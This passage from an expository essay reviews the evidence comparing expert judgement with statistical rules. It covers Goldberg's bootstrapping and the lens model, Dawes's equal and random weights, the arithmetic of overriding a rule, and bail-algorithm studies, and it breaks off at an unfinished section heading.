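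Extra information did not reliably help experts. Sarbin's counsellors had far more information than the equation and still failed to beat it. In Grove's meta-analysis, experts did worse relative to rules when they had clinical interview data. Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may give too much weight to a candidate's personality or manner, even when these are unrelated to later performance. Grove's comparison can't prove that interviews caused the worse relative results, however, because studies with interviews may differ from the others in many ways.

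Knowing the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is among people like those being assessed, seems to help clinicians. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a smaller gap in accuracy between clinicians and statistical rules when clinicians had this information. Someone who knows that 10% of a group reoffends is less likely to predict that half of it will.

The type of rule also affected the results. In Grove's meta-analysis, equations with fitted weights did best, and plain sums of raw scores did less well. Formulas in which the effect of one cue depends on another increased the rules' lead by only about two percentage points when one study was excluded. That study, by Lewis Goldberg (1965), tested a very large number of formulas on one personality questionnaire and accounted for almost all of these formulas' apparent advantage.

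Simple rules have a weaker record in medical diagnosis than the overall tally suggests. The few studies that directly compare diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement have rarely found the rules superior. Rules and doctors tend to differ in their threshold for calling a patient ill, so one misses fewer cases and the other raises fewer false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

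### Whether the experts had a fair chance

Robert Holt was one of Meehl's most persistent critics. From the late 1950s he argued that many of the studies compared a carefully developed formula with what he called naive clinical prediction. The clinicians often had to predict something they knew little about, such as success in an unfamiliar kind of training, without first studying what success required. Holt thought a fair test would let clinicians prepare as thoroughly as the people who built the formula. He also stressed how much judgement goes into choosing the cues and the criterion before any formula exists.

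Holt's second point is right, and it fits Meehl's distinction between collecting information and combining it. His first point is a reasonable objection to some of the early studies. It is harder to apply to the hiring studies, in which the experts knew the jobs and organisations and had extensive information about the candidates, but still predicted job performance less well than the formula. Holt's argument also suggests that experienced, highly trained experts should close the gap, and Grove's meta-analysis found little sign that they do. Neither result is quite the test he wanted, because knowing a job is not the same as preparing systematically to predict who will succeed in it.

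### Weak and contaminated criteria

Other objections concern the outcomes used to score the predictions. Some outcomes are measured unreliably. A supervisor's rating of an employee, for example, may depend partly on the supervisor's mood. This lowers the apparent validity of both methods and makes the gap between them look smaller. In an example from Kuncel and colleagues, correlations of 0.25 and 0.30 with an unreliable rating correspond to 0.32 and 0.39 with a perfectly reliable one.

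Contamination is a more serious problem, which occurs when the people who judge the outcome know what the expert predicted or made the prediction themselves. In Wittman's study, the therapy staff met to decide how well each patient had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier forecasts influenced those decisions, which would have made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were. The scale was still far more accurate, so contamination can't explain its advantage.

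Outcomes are also missing for rejected applicants, since an employer never finds out how well they would have performed. The applicants it hires tend to have similar scores, which makes any predictor look weaker than it would in the full pool. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this, but they expect a correction would increase the formula's lead. That is less certain where the experts' own ratings decided who was hired. The ratings of the people hired would then be bunched more tightly than their formula scores, and the missing outcomes would understate the experts' accuracy more than the formula's.

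### The quality of the studies on reoffending

The most detailed criticism concerns predictions of crime and violence. In an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews), Viljoen and colleagues found nine reviews that compared experts' unaided judgement with structured methods, such as risk scores. They then examined 46 of the studies of unaided judgement that those reviews relied on, covering 11,174 people.

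They rated 41 of the 46 studies, or 89%, as having a high risk of bias. Nearly two thirds dated from the 1980s or earlier. Only 12 compared unaided judgement with a risk assessment tool on the same people, and 25 examined unaided judgement alone. If a reviewer takes the experts' accuracy from one set of prisons and the tools' accuracy from another, the gap may be due to differences between the prisoners rather than between the methods.

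Many of the studies did not measure predictions. Only 15 used an explicit judgement of risk. In 19, the researchers inferred the judgement from a legal decision, for example by assuming that anyone recommended for release had been judged low-risk. But a board might recommend release for other reasons, such as illness or a long time already served. If that person reoffended, the researchers would count a failed prediction even though nobody had made one.

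Most of the statistical models in these studies had not been tested on new cases, so overfitting may have inflated their accuracy. Researchers also did all of the structured scoring, solely for research, whereas professionals made most of the unaided judgements in the course of their work. Part of the apparent advantage of structured methods may therefore have come from comparing careful researchers with busy staff.

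The legal scholar Sonja Starr had already argued in 2014 that there was "no persuasive evidence" that risk tools predict reoffending better than judges do. She noted that statistical methods did only modestly better on average and that most of the studies came from other fields, such as medicine and business. Her scepticism was reasonable at the time, given the evidence the umbrella review later described.

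To fill this gap, the same research group registered a plan in advance and reviewed only studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) covers 31 studies with 169 effect sizes, based on 45,673 judgements of risk. Total scores on the tools had significantly higher predictive validity than unaided judgement for violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind. This advantage held after the researchers accounted for the risk of bias in each study, and across different populations, assessment settings and ways of measuring the outcome.

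This is the best available answer to the criticisms in the umbrella review. Direct comparison deals with the problem of different populations, and adjusting for bias makes it unlikely that the weakest studies produced the whole result. The gap may still be small, because with this many judgements even a modest difference can be statistically significant.

It also matters who tested a tool. Palo Alto University describes a 2013 meta-analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel, who found that a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity that independent researchers did. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed the conflict of interest.

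A tool can beat unaided judgement and still make many mistakes. An earlier meta-analysis by Fazel and colleagues (2012) covered 24,827 people. On average, only 41% of the people that violence-prediction tools classed as high-risk went on to commit a violent offence, while 91% of those classed as low-risk did not. If a court detained everyone in the high-risk group, most of them would be people who would not have committed a violent offence.

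### Tasks without a recorded outcome

All of these comparisons depend on a record of what happened, and some of the records are themselves ratings. A new prison sentence is recorded independently of the psychiatrist who predicted it. But supervisors rated job performance in Kuncel's studies, and staff judged the outcomes of Wittman's patients at a meeting. A formula that beats an expert on these ratings is better at predicting other people's judgements, including their biases.

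Some tasks, such as judging whether an essay is elegant or an AI system's explanation is clear, have no outcome to look up. The 64 wins for rules and 8 for experts all came from tasks with a recorded outcome, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a model would do these other tasks better than a person.

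## Studies that replace an expert with a model of that expert

Setting the weights in an actuarial rule requires knowing how past cases turned out, and often nobody does. Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970) gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates each caller's risk over the phone. The psychologist can note callers' sex, education, past attempts and access to a weapon, but only occasionally learns what happened to them. Goldberg asked whether, if these ratings correlated 0.40 with what callers went on to do, the correlation could be raised to, say, 0.50 without collecting any outcomes.

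Bootstrapping replaces an expert, such as a psychologist, with a formula that reproduces his usual way of weighing the facts. The formula might predict better than he does, because some of his error is noise that comes from tiredness, boredom or distraction, and the formula leaves that noise out.

### Fitting an equation to a judge's ratings

An expert rates a set of cases, each described by the same list of numbers. An analyst then uses regression to find the weights on those numbers that best reproduce the ratings. For example, an admissions officer's ratings might be roughly 0.6 times the applicant's test score plus 0.3 times their school grades, with both on a common scale. The equation can then rate new applicants. The analyst does not use any data on how applicants did after admission.

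The idea of modeling an expert's judgments is older than the debate over clinical prediction. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, who suggested using linear models to work out what corn judges had in mind.

By 1970, ten years of research had found that a weighted sum could reproduce many experts' ratings about as well as the experts could reproduce their own. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called these weighted sums "paramorphic", meaning that they imitate a judge's answers without describing the thinking behind them.

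Replacing the judge with the equation removes noise, which improves accuracy, but it also removes any sound judgement that a weighted sum can't express, such as knowing that a high score on one scale matters only if another score is low. Goldberg wanted to find out which effect was larger in practice.

### Goldberg's 29 psychologists

He reanalysed data that Paul Meehl had collected on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a questionnaire that produces a profile of 11 scores, and had been diagnosed with either psychosis (47%) or neurosis. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists of varying experience to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

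The psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in a fixed bell-shaped pattern, so a judge who believed psychosis was common couldn't rate everyone high. Goldberg measured each judge's validity as the correlation between their ratings and the diagnoses.

Meehl had chosen this task because it seemed poorly suited to simple equations. Psychologists who used the MMPI believed that psychosis was revealed by the pattern among the scores, which adding them up would miss.

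Goldberg fitted an equation with 11 weights to each psychologist's ratings, and used the patients' actual diagnoses only to measure accuracy. Of the 29 equations, 25 (86%) were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. The average gain was small, from a validity of 0.28 for the psychologists to 0.31 for the equations. The largest gain was 0.07, and the largest loss was about 0.01.

The equations never used the diagnoses, so they couldn't overfit to them as an actuarial rule can. But with few ratings, the weights may reflect a judge's accidental choices as well as the usual ones. Goldberg therefore also fitted the models to the ratings of some patients and compared judge and model on the rest.

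| Patients used to fit each model | Patients used in the comparison | Models that beat their judge |
|---|---|---|
| 861 | The same 861 | 86% |
| 430 | The other 431 | 86% |
| 215 | The other 646 | 79% |
| 123 | The other 738 | 79% |
| 86 | The other 775 | 72% |

The psychologists were most accurate on the 200 patients from one setting, but even there each of the 29 models beat the psychologist it was based on. When Goldberg fitted the models to only 33 of those patients, or three patients for each weight in a model, 62% of the models still beat their psychologists on the other 167.

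The overall figure does not show how much the results varied between hospitals. The typical model beat the typical judge in five of the seven samples. Goldberg's table marks three samples as "uncontaminated", presumably because the staff who made the diagnoses had not relied on the MMPI. In two of these, with 77 and 42 patients, the model beat the judge by 0.02 and 0.10. In the third, with 181 patients, it fell short by 0.07, the only sizeable loss in the study. Weighted by the number of patients, the models did slightly worse than the judges across these three samples. The study is good evidence that a model can beat the person it imitates, but weaker evidence that it usually will when the outcome is determined without using the cues.

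### The lens model equation

Goldberg explained his results with an equation that Kenneth Hammond and colleagues introduced in 1964 and Ledyard Tucker rewrote the same year. The equation belongs to a tradition started by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who pictured cues as a lens through which a person sees an outcome they can't observe directly. The person's judgement and the outcome can each be written as a weighted sum of the same cues plus a remainder.

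The equation for the judge's validity, $r_a$, is:

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The table explains the terms and gives Goldberg's figures for all 861 patients. The "typical judge" column contains averages over the 29 psychologists. The composite judge is the average of all 29 ratings of each patient.

| Term | Meaning | Typical judge | Composite judge |
|---|---|---|---|
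| *G* | Correlation between two weighted sums of the cues, one fitted to the judge's ratings and one fitted to the true outcomes | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *R*ₑ | How well the best weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| *R*ₛ | How well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces the judge's ratings | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| *C* | Correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained | 0.08 | 0.13 |

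The equation has only two terms because the part of the ratings or outcomes that a regression leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with the cues in the cases used to fit it. A judge's ratings can therefore correlate with the outcomes only if the two weighted sums correlate with each other, which is the term with *G*, or the two unexplained parts do, which is the term with *C*.

*R*ₑ depends on the task, not on the judge. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) relate it to "objective ignorance", which they estimate as 1 − *R*ₑ². In Goldberg's data that is about 0.79, so even ideal weights would leave about 79% of the variation in diagnoses unexplained. They relate *R*ₛ to "occasion noise", the variation in one person's judgements from one occasion to the next. The match isn't exact, because *R*ₛ also falls if a judge uses the cues in some consistent way that a weighted sum can't reproduce. A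 positive *C* may mean that the judge is doing this and that it helps, or that the judge is using valid information the analyst left out.

A model of the judge is itself a weighted sum, so for the model *R*ₛ is 1 and the term with *C* disappears. The model's validity, $r_m$, is:

$$r_m = G R_e$$

Subtracting one validity from the other gives the gain from modelling:

$$r_m - r_a = G R_e (1 - R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

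For the typical judge, *G* × *R*ₑ is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.313. Perfect consistency adds 0.313 × 0.23 = 0.072, and dropping the leftover judgement subtracts 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The net gain is 0.026, which matches the rise from 0.28 to 0.31.

The formula also shows when modelling is worthwhile. If a weighted sum predicts the outcome perfectly, *R*ₑ is 1, modelling discards nothing useful, and the model will beat any inconsistent judge whose validity is above zero. As *R*ₛ approaches 1, there is less noise to remove, and the judge and the model give almost the same ratings. Between these extremes, the result depends on *C*. If the typical judge's *C* were about 0.13 instead of 0.08, with the other figures unchanged, the judge and the model would tie.

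### The average of all 29 psychologists

The composite judge had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical model's 0.31, but modelling the composite lowered its validity to 0.33. *G* × *R*ₑ for the composite is 0.72 × 0.46 = 0.331, so the model's consistency adds only 0.331 × 0.11 = 0.036. Dropping the part of the composite's judgments that the model doesn't capture subtracts 0.13 × 0.89 × 0.45 = 0.052, which leaves a net loss of about 0.02.

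Averaging the psychologists' ratings had already removed most of the noise, which is why *R*ₛ rose from 0.77 to 0.89. *C* rose too, presumably because the psychologists shared some sound judgement that a weighted sum of the scores couldn't capture and that noise had obscured in each person's ratings. A model of the composite left out that judgement and had little noise left to remove.

| Method | Validity for all 861 patients |
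|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| Actuarial formula adding three scores and subtracting two | 0.44 |
| Most accurate model of a judge | 0.43 |
| Most accurate judge | 0.39 |
| Composite judge | 0.35 |
| Model of the composite judge | 0.33 |
| Typical model of a judge | 0.31 |
| Typical judge | 0.28 |
| Least accurate model of a judge | 0.16 |
| Least accurate judge | 0.14 |

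A little more algebra shows how few judges it takes to match the model. If *n* judges have an average validity of $\bar r$, their ratings are equally spread out and correlate with one another by $\rho$ on average, then the validity of their average is:

$$r_{\text{composite}} = \frac{\bar r}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/n}}$$

With 29 judges, an average validity of 0.28 and a composite validity of 0.35, $\rho$ is about 0.63. The averaged judgments of two such judges would then have a validity of 0.28/√0.815, or 0.31, the same as the typical model. So in this study, replacing a psychologist with a model of that psychologist improved validity about as much as averaging in a second psychologist's judgments would have.

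The same formula limits how much averaging can help. However many such judges took part, their composite would not exceed 0.28/√0.63, or about 0.35, which the 29 psychologists had already reached. The gap between this limit and the simple actuarial formula's 0.44 was due to errors the judges shared rather than noise.

Other evidence that Goldberg cites also supports averaging. In a 1967 study by Robert Winkler, people predicted the point margins of each week's football games, and the average of their predictions always scored better than the average participant. Goldberg thought modelling might still improve a composite of only a few judges. John Cooke had fitted an equation to the pooled ratings of six MMPI experts, but his analysis could not show whether the equation or the pooled ratings were more valid.

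The drawback of a composite is that every judge has to rate every case, whereas an equation needs the judges only once. Goldberg would have liked to use the one model that scored 0.43, but he saw no way to identify the psychologist behind it without the diagnoses. Consistent judges were no more accurate than inconsistent ones. Judges who agreed closely with the composite produced models about as good as the composite, while judges who disagreed with it produced models that were either much better or much worse. He advised modeling the composite, or the judge closest to it, if experts' time was scarce, and using the composite itself if a small gain in accuracy mattered a great deal.

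### Random and equal weights

In 1971 Robyn Dawes explained bootstrapping much as Goldberg did. He argued that experts follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that the model extracts those principles. Dawes (1972) withdrew this explanation a year later in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, writing "I was wrong." He had realized that the comparison between judge and model left out the possibility that almost any linear model would beat the judge, wherever its weights came from.

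To test this, Dawes had a research assistant build models with random weights. Someone first decided which way each cue should count, so that, for example, better grades always improved a student's prediction. The cues also had to be on a common scale. The computer then drew the size of each weight at random, 10,000 times for each data set. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974, and Dawes later reprinted them with an extra column for the weights that were best in hindsight.

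| Task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students predicting first-year graduate grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon students predicting the same grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Admissions committee predicting faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
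| Estimating the value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights beat the judges in four of the five tasks and tied them in the fifth. On average, random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, so the judges' own weights added little. Equal weights beat both the judges and their models in all five tasks.

A random model and a model of a judge are equally consistent, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from their weights. Judges' weights clearly improved accuracy only in the ellipse experiment, where people estimated a value that the experimenters had calculated from each figure's size, shape and greyness, and learned the right answer after every trial. The psychologists and admissions committee had no such feedback, which may be why their weights were no better than random ones.

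These results undermine the claim that bootstrapping captures an expert's special knowledge of how much each cue matters. Dawes wasn't quite ready to give up that idea in 1972, and said only that the simpler explanation "may" be right. Noise remains an explanation, because a random model is free of noise too, and that accounts for much of its success.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases in much the same order. Suppose one formula counts the first of two cues double and another counts the second cue double. If the cues are unrelated, the two formulas' predictions still correlate 0.80. If the cues correlate 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the predictions correlate 0.93. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" for this. Accuracy falls only slightly when the weights move some distance from their best values.

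Equal weights must do better than random weights on average, for the same reason that a composite judge does better than a typical one. Averaging the predictions of all the random models gives the equal-weights model, because random weighting favours no cue in the long run. The formula for composite judges also applies to cues. For example, three cues that each correlate 0.30 with an outcome and 0.20 with one another have a combined validity of 0.44.

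Equal weights can even beat weights fitted to the outcomes when there are too few cases to estimate the weights well, as they did in three of the five tasks. Dawes suggests that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they outperform equal weights on new cases. Goldberg had 861 patients, or 78 per cue, and fitted weights reached a validity of 0.46, compared with 0.34 for equal weights.

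The random models still relied on human expertise, because people had chosen the cues, recorded them as numbers and decided whether each should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes argues that experts do this part of the work well, and he quotes his and Corrigan's conclusion that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add." One of his examples is a formula that predicts marital happiness from the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. Among 42 couples who kept records, only 2 of the 30 happy ones argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy ones did. The example shows that two well-chosen cues can predict well, but not that they outperform marriage counsellors, since no counsellor made predictions for comparison.

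### Dawes's admissions data

Equal weights seem to beat the experts most easily in the admissions study, which covered 111 students who entered the University of Oregon's psychology department between 1964 and 1967. In spring 1969, the faculty rated them on a scale from 5 (outstanding) to 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty). The three cues were each student's score on the Graduate Record Examination, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the college they had attended.

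The committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. A model of the committee reached 0.25, weights fitted to the outcomes reached 0.38 on new cases, and an equal-weighted sum reached 0.48. The 0.19 is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale slightly from year to year. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. The data also exclude rejected applicants, as in the hiring studies, so the 0.19 probably understates the committee's accuracy.

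The studies of grade prediction at Illinois and Oregon provide firmer evidence. In a study by Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen, 80 graduate students at Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten cues, including test scores, college grades and personality ratings. In all 80 cases, a model of the student's predictions was more accurate than the student. The same was true for 40 of the 41 Oregon students who did the same task. However, these judges were students, not admissions officers.

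In a newer study of hiring, *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) compared experts' judgements of 847 people, in three datasets, with predictions from several kinds of weights, including one arbitrary set applied to every candidate and weights that were completely random. The consistent arbitrary weights reliably beat the experts in all three datasets. In two of them, the experts' accuracy fell within the range of the completely random weights. This suggests that inconsistency explains much of the experts' poor accuracy, and Yu and Kuncel recommend either controlling it directly or averaging the judgements of several experts.

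Some critics have objected to comparing methods by their correlations at all. William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke pointed out that a correlation ignores the consequences of misclassifying a patient or turning away a good student. Dawes answered that a graduate school with a fixed number of places needs to rank its applicants, and a correlation reflects how well it does so. His answer is a good one for admissions but less convincing for psychiatric diagnosis, where a clinician must choose between two treatments and one kind of mistake may do far more harm than the other.

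### An exception and its reanalysis

In 1979 Dawes knew of one published study in which bootstrapping had failed. Robert Libby had given 43 bank loan officers five financial ratios for each of 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years. On average the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and models of the officers classified 72% correctly. 77% of the officers beat their own models. Libby suggested that bootstrapping failed because the officers were highly skilled and the outcome was unusually clear-cut.

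Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few firms far from the rest. In a weighted sum, one such extreme value can swamp the other cues. He rescaled the ratios, fitted the models again, and found that 72% of the models now beat their officers. The officers and firms were the same in both analyses, so the result depended on how the person building the models scaled the ratios.

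One of the ratios, assets to liabilities, was a better predictor than either set of models. It classified 80% of the firms correctly by itself, and only 9 of the 43 officers did better.

### Five decades of studies

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected the terms of the lens model equation from 78 papers, covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) The tasks included predicting violence among prison inmates, forecasting hail and many abstract laboratory exercises. On average, people's validity was 0.55, and that of the models of those people was 0.64.

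| Type of task | Number of tasks | Average gain from modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Judges were novices | 200 | 0.11 |
| Judges had some training | 29 | 0.05 |
| Judges were experts | 27 | 0.01 |
| Laboratory study | 208 | 0.10 |
| Field study | 48 | 0.06 |

The average gain of 0.09 therefore comes mostly from novices in laboratories. The gain is almost zero for experts, the people an employer or hospital would want to replace. The average *C* was 0.17 in the tasks with experts and 0.03 in those with novices, so a weighted sum seems to leave out more valid judgement for experts than for novices. Experts were no more accurate than novices overall, but their tasks were different and somewhat less predictable.

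Gains were also smaller when judges had to find or work out the cues instead of receiving them as numbers. A clinician who interviews a patient may take in more than the researcher writes down, and a model fitted to the written cues would leave out the rest.

Many papers didn't report *C*, and Karelaia and Hogarth then assumed that it was zero, which favours the models. They thought this reasonable for experiments whose designers had made the outcome a simple sum of the cues plus chance. But with *C* at zero, the judge's validity is *G* × *R*ₑ × *R*ₛ and the model's is *G* × *R*ₑ, so a model of any judge with some validity must be more accurate than the judge unless the judge is perfectly consistent. The gain in those tasks therefore measures the judges' inconsistency and doesn't test whether modelling them would help. Karelaia and Hogarth also say that a model of a judge can be properly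 tested only on new cases, and most of their data did not allow this.

Measurement error may have the opposite effect, making bootstrapping look less successful than it is. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* reached this conclusion after correcting for such error in 31 studies with 1,151 people. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, again found that models of judges beat the judges. The advantage was larger when the criterion was objective than when it was a test score or a subjective opinion.

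### Misconceptions that judges share

All of this research concerns tasks with known outcomes, although bootstrapping is meant for tasks without them. Goldberg reasoned that if models beat judges whenever outcomes are known, they should also do so when outcomes are unknown. This is plausible for noise, since people are presumably no more consistent when their judgments can't be checked, but noise is only part of a judge's error.

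Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser described the limit of such models in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes. They expected a model to be somewhat more valid than the people it imitated, because it would be without their changing standards and lapses of attention. A model fitted to several judges would also cancel out each one's peculiarities. But if the judges had "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information", the model would weight that information wrongly too.

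Suppose an admissions committee gives equal weight to applicants' test scores and to how polished they seem, and polish is unrelated to test scores and later success. *G* is then about 0.71. If test scores correlate 0.60 with success, *R*ₛ is 0.80, and the part of the ratings that the model misses doesn't help predict success, the committee's validity is 0.71 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.34. Replacing the committee with a model of its ratings raises this to 0.42. A model that ignored polish would raise it to 0.60. The model of the committee therefore recovers about a third of the lost accuracy, and collecting more ratings would not recover the rest.

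Goldberg's psychologists were in a similar position. Averaging all 29 of them raised *G* only from 0.68 to 0.72, and modelling them does not change *G* at all. Goldberg could calculate *G* because he had the diagnoses. Without outcomes, an analyst can still calculate *R*ₛ, which measures how closely the model reproduces the judges' ratings. But a model of judges who all admire polish could have a very high *R*ₛ. The same is true of a reward model checked only against human preferences.

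## Exceptions the rule cannot see, and what happens when people override it

A rule fitted to outcomes avoids the misconceptions that a model of the raters copies. But the rule can use only the cues its builders chose, and sometimes a person knows a fact that those cues don't cover.

Paul Meehl's example is a professor who likes the cinema. Going by past records, there is a 90% chance that he will see a film this Friday. On Friday morning he breaks his leg. Anyone sensible who hears the news will abandon the 90% estimate and predict that he'll stay at home.

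Meehl used the broken leg example in his 1954 book and returned to it in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* The example is persuasive because a broken leg is rare, easy to verify and decisive. Whoever compiled the records had no reason to include something so rare, doctors can confirm the break and will agree about it, and it keeps nearly everyone at home whatever their taste in films.

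Meehl thought that most of the exceptions clinicians claim are quite different. A counsellor might expect a student with excellent test scores to fail because the student is secretly afraid of outdoing his father. Another counsellor may see no such fear, and even if it is real, the prediction depends on a doubtful theory about how such fears affect grades. Meehl concluded that someone who has a formula should overrule it very rarely. He also pointed out that no formula existed for most clinical decisions, so clinicians had to use their own judgment.

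### The arithmetic of overriding

Suppose a person overrides a share *f* of a rule's yes-or-no predictions, and is right in a share *p* of those cases. Each correct override turns a mistake into a correct prediction, and each wrong one does the reverse. The change in accuracy is therefore:

$$fp - f(1-p) = f(2p-1)$$

Overriding the rule in 10% of cases raises accuracy by 2 percentage points if 60% of the overrides are right, and lowers it by 2 points if 40% are right. The overrides break even when half of them are right, however accurate the rule is.

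When a rule is good, it is hard for even 50% of overrides to be right, because there are few mistakes to find. If a rule is right 90% of the time, someone who overrides ten of every 100 cases at random will correct about one mistake and spoil nine correct predictions. To raise accuracy by 2 percentage points with the same ten overrides, she has to find six of the rule's ten mistakes while overriding only four of its 90 correct predictions.

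| Accuracy of the rule | Random overrides that are right | Effect of overriding 10% of cases at random |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | −2 points |
| 75% | 25% | −5 points |
| 90% | 10% | −8 points |

Broken legs are too rare to raise average accuracy much, and overrides based on weaker exceptions can easily cancel the gain. Suppose a reviewer looks at 1,000 predictions and overrides 100, ten because of broken legs and 90 on hunches. She is right about all ten broken legs but only 30 of the hunches. Her overrides therefore correct 40 errors and introduce 60, so accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. If she had overridden the rule only for the broken legs, accuracy would have risen by 1 point. She will probably remember those ten cases and cite them if anyone proposes to stop her from overriding the rule.

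This arithmetic treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If releasing a man who then attacks someone is four times as bad as detaining a harmless one, detention is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 20%. Overrides made on that basis could do more good than harm even if most of them were wrong. But if everyone agreed on the ratio, the rule's designers could move its cutoff to match. Frequent overrides may therefore reflect disagreement about how bad each mistake is rather than better predictions, and researchers who study overrides have to separate the two.

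### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

To count correct overrides, researchers must know what would have happened without them. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it also affects hiring studies, which lack outcomes for rejected applicants. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

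Suppose a judge and a rule would each release 80 of the same 100 defendants, and 70 of the people they would release are the same. The judge releases ten people whom the rule would have detained, and three of them are arrested again. The rule would have released ten people whom the judge detained. The rule is better if fewer than three of those ten would have been arrested again, but we can't observe that number because they were detained, and it could be anything from zero to ten.

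Filling the gap with the records of released defendants who had the same scores assumes that the judge had no good reason to detain the people she did, which rules out broken legs from the start. If she noticed something alarming that the score leaves out, the detained defendants are more dangerous than released ones with the same score, and the substitution makes the rule look better than it is.

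In a 2018 study of bail in New York City, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used differences between judges to get round the problem. Chance largely determined which judge heard a case, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was on record, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail, starting with the riskiest. The algorithm could reduce misconduct as much as the stricter judges did while jailing only 48.2% as many additional people.

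They also calculated that an algorithm that re-ranked every case would have cut misconduct before trial by between 14.4% and 24.7% while jailing defendants at the same rate as the judges. The lower figure in effect assumes the worst case for the algorithm, that every jailed defendant would have offended if released. This is strong evidence that an algorithm can beat judges working alone, but it doesn't show whether a judge who sees an algorithm's recommendation can improve on it.

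### Bail judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied that question in a large mid-Atlantic city. Bail judges there may legally consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new offence before trial. An algorithm adds up points for facts such as age at first arrest and number of pending charges, then converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new crime, about 16% of defendants.

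The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They detained 12% of the people it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The researchers had these reports, so they could see most of what each judge knew. The reports included facts that the score left out, such as details of the charges or a note that the defendant might be mentally ill.

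To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores. A judge who ranked defendants in the same order as the algorithm would therefore do exactly as well, even if the judge wanted to detain more people than the algorithm's designers did.

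They dealt with the missing outcomes much as Kleinberg's team had, by using the near-random assignment of judges. Some judges released almost everyone whose score was below a given cutoff. For each cutoff, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how many of those defendants would have offended if judges had released them all. Without such a method, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

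Using the method, the researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society, so the judges were probably not just focusing on the most serious crimes.

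Judging from these figures, roughly 40% of the overrides were right. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, so 2.4 points is about two more released people who missed court or were arrested. With the number of releases held fixed, about two more people were also jailed who would have done neither. That makes about four extra mistakes per 100 defendants, so about seven of the 18 overrides must have been right and 11 wrong. The calculation is approximate because the study moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge.

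Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It is also easy to misread, because a lower misconduct rate can still mean more misconduct in total. Releasing everyone would have lowered the estimated rate from 15.9% to 14.7%, but about 15 of every 100 defendants would have missed court or been arrested, compared with about 13 when the judges released 83.

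The version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same 90%.

### What the better judges did differently

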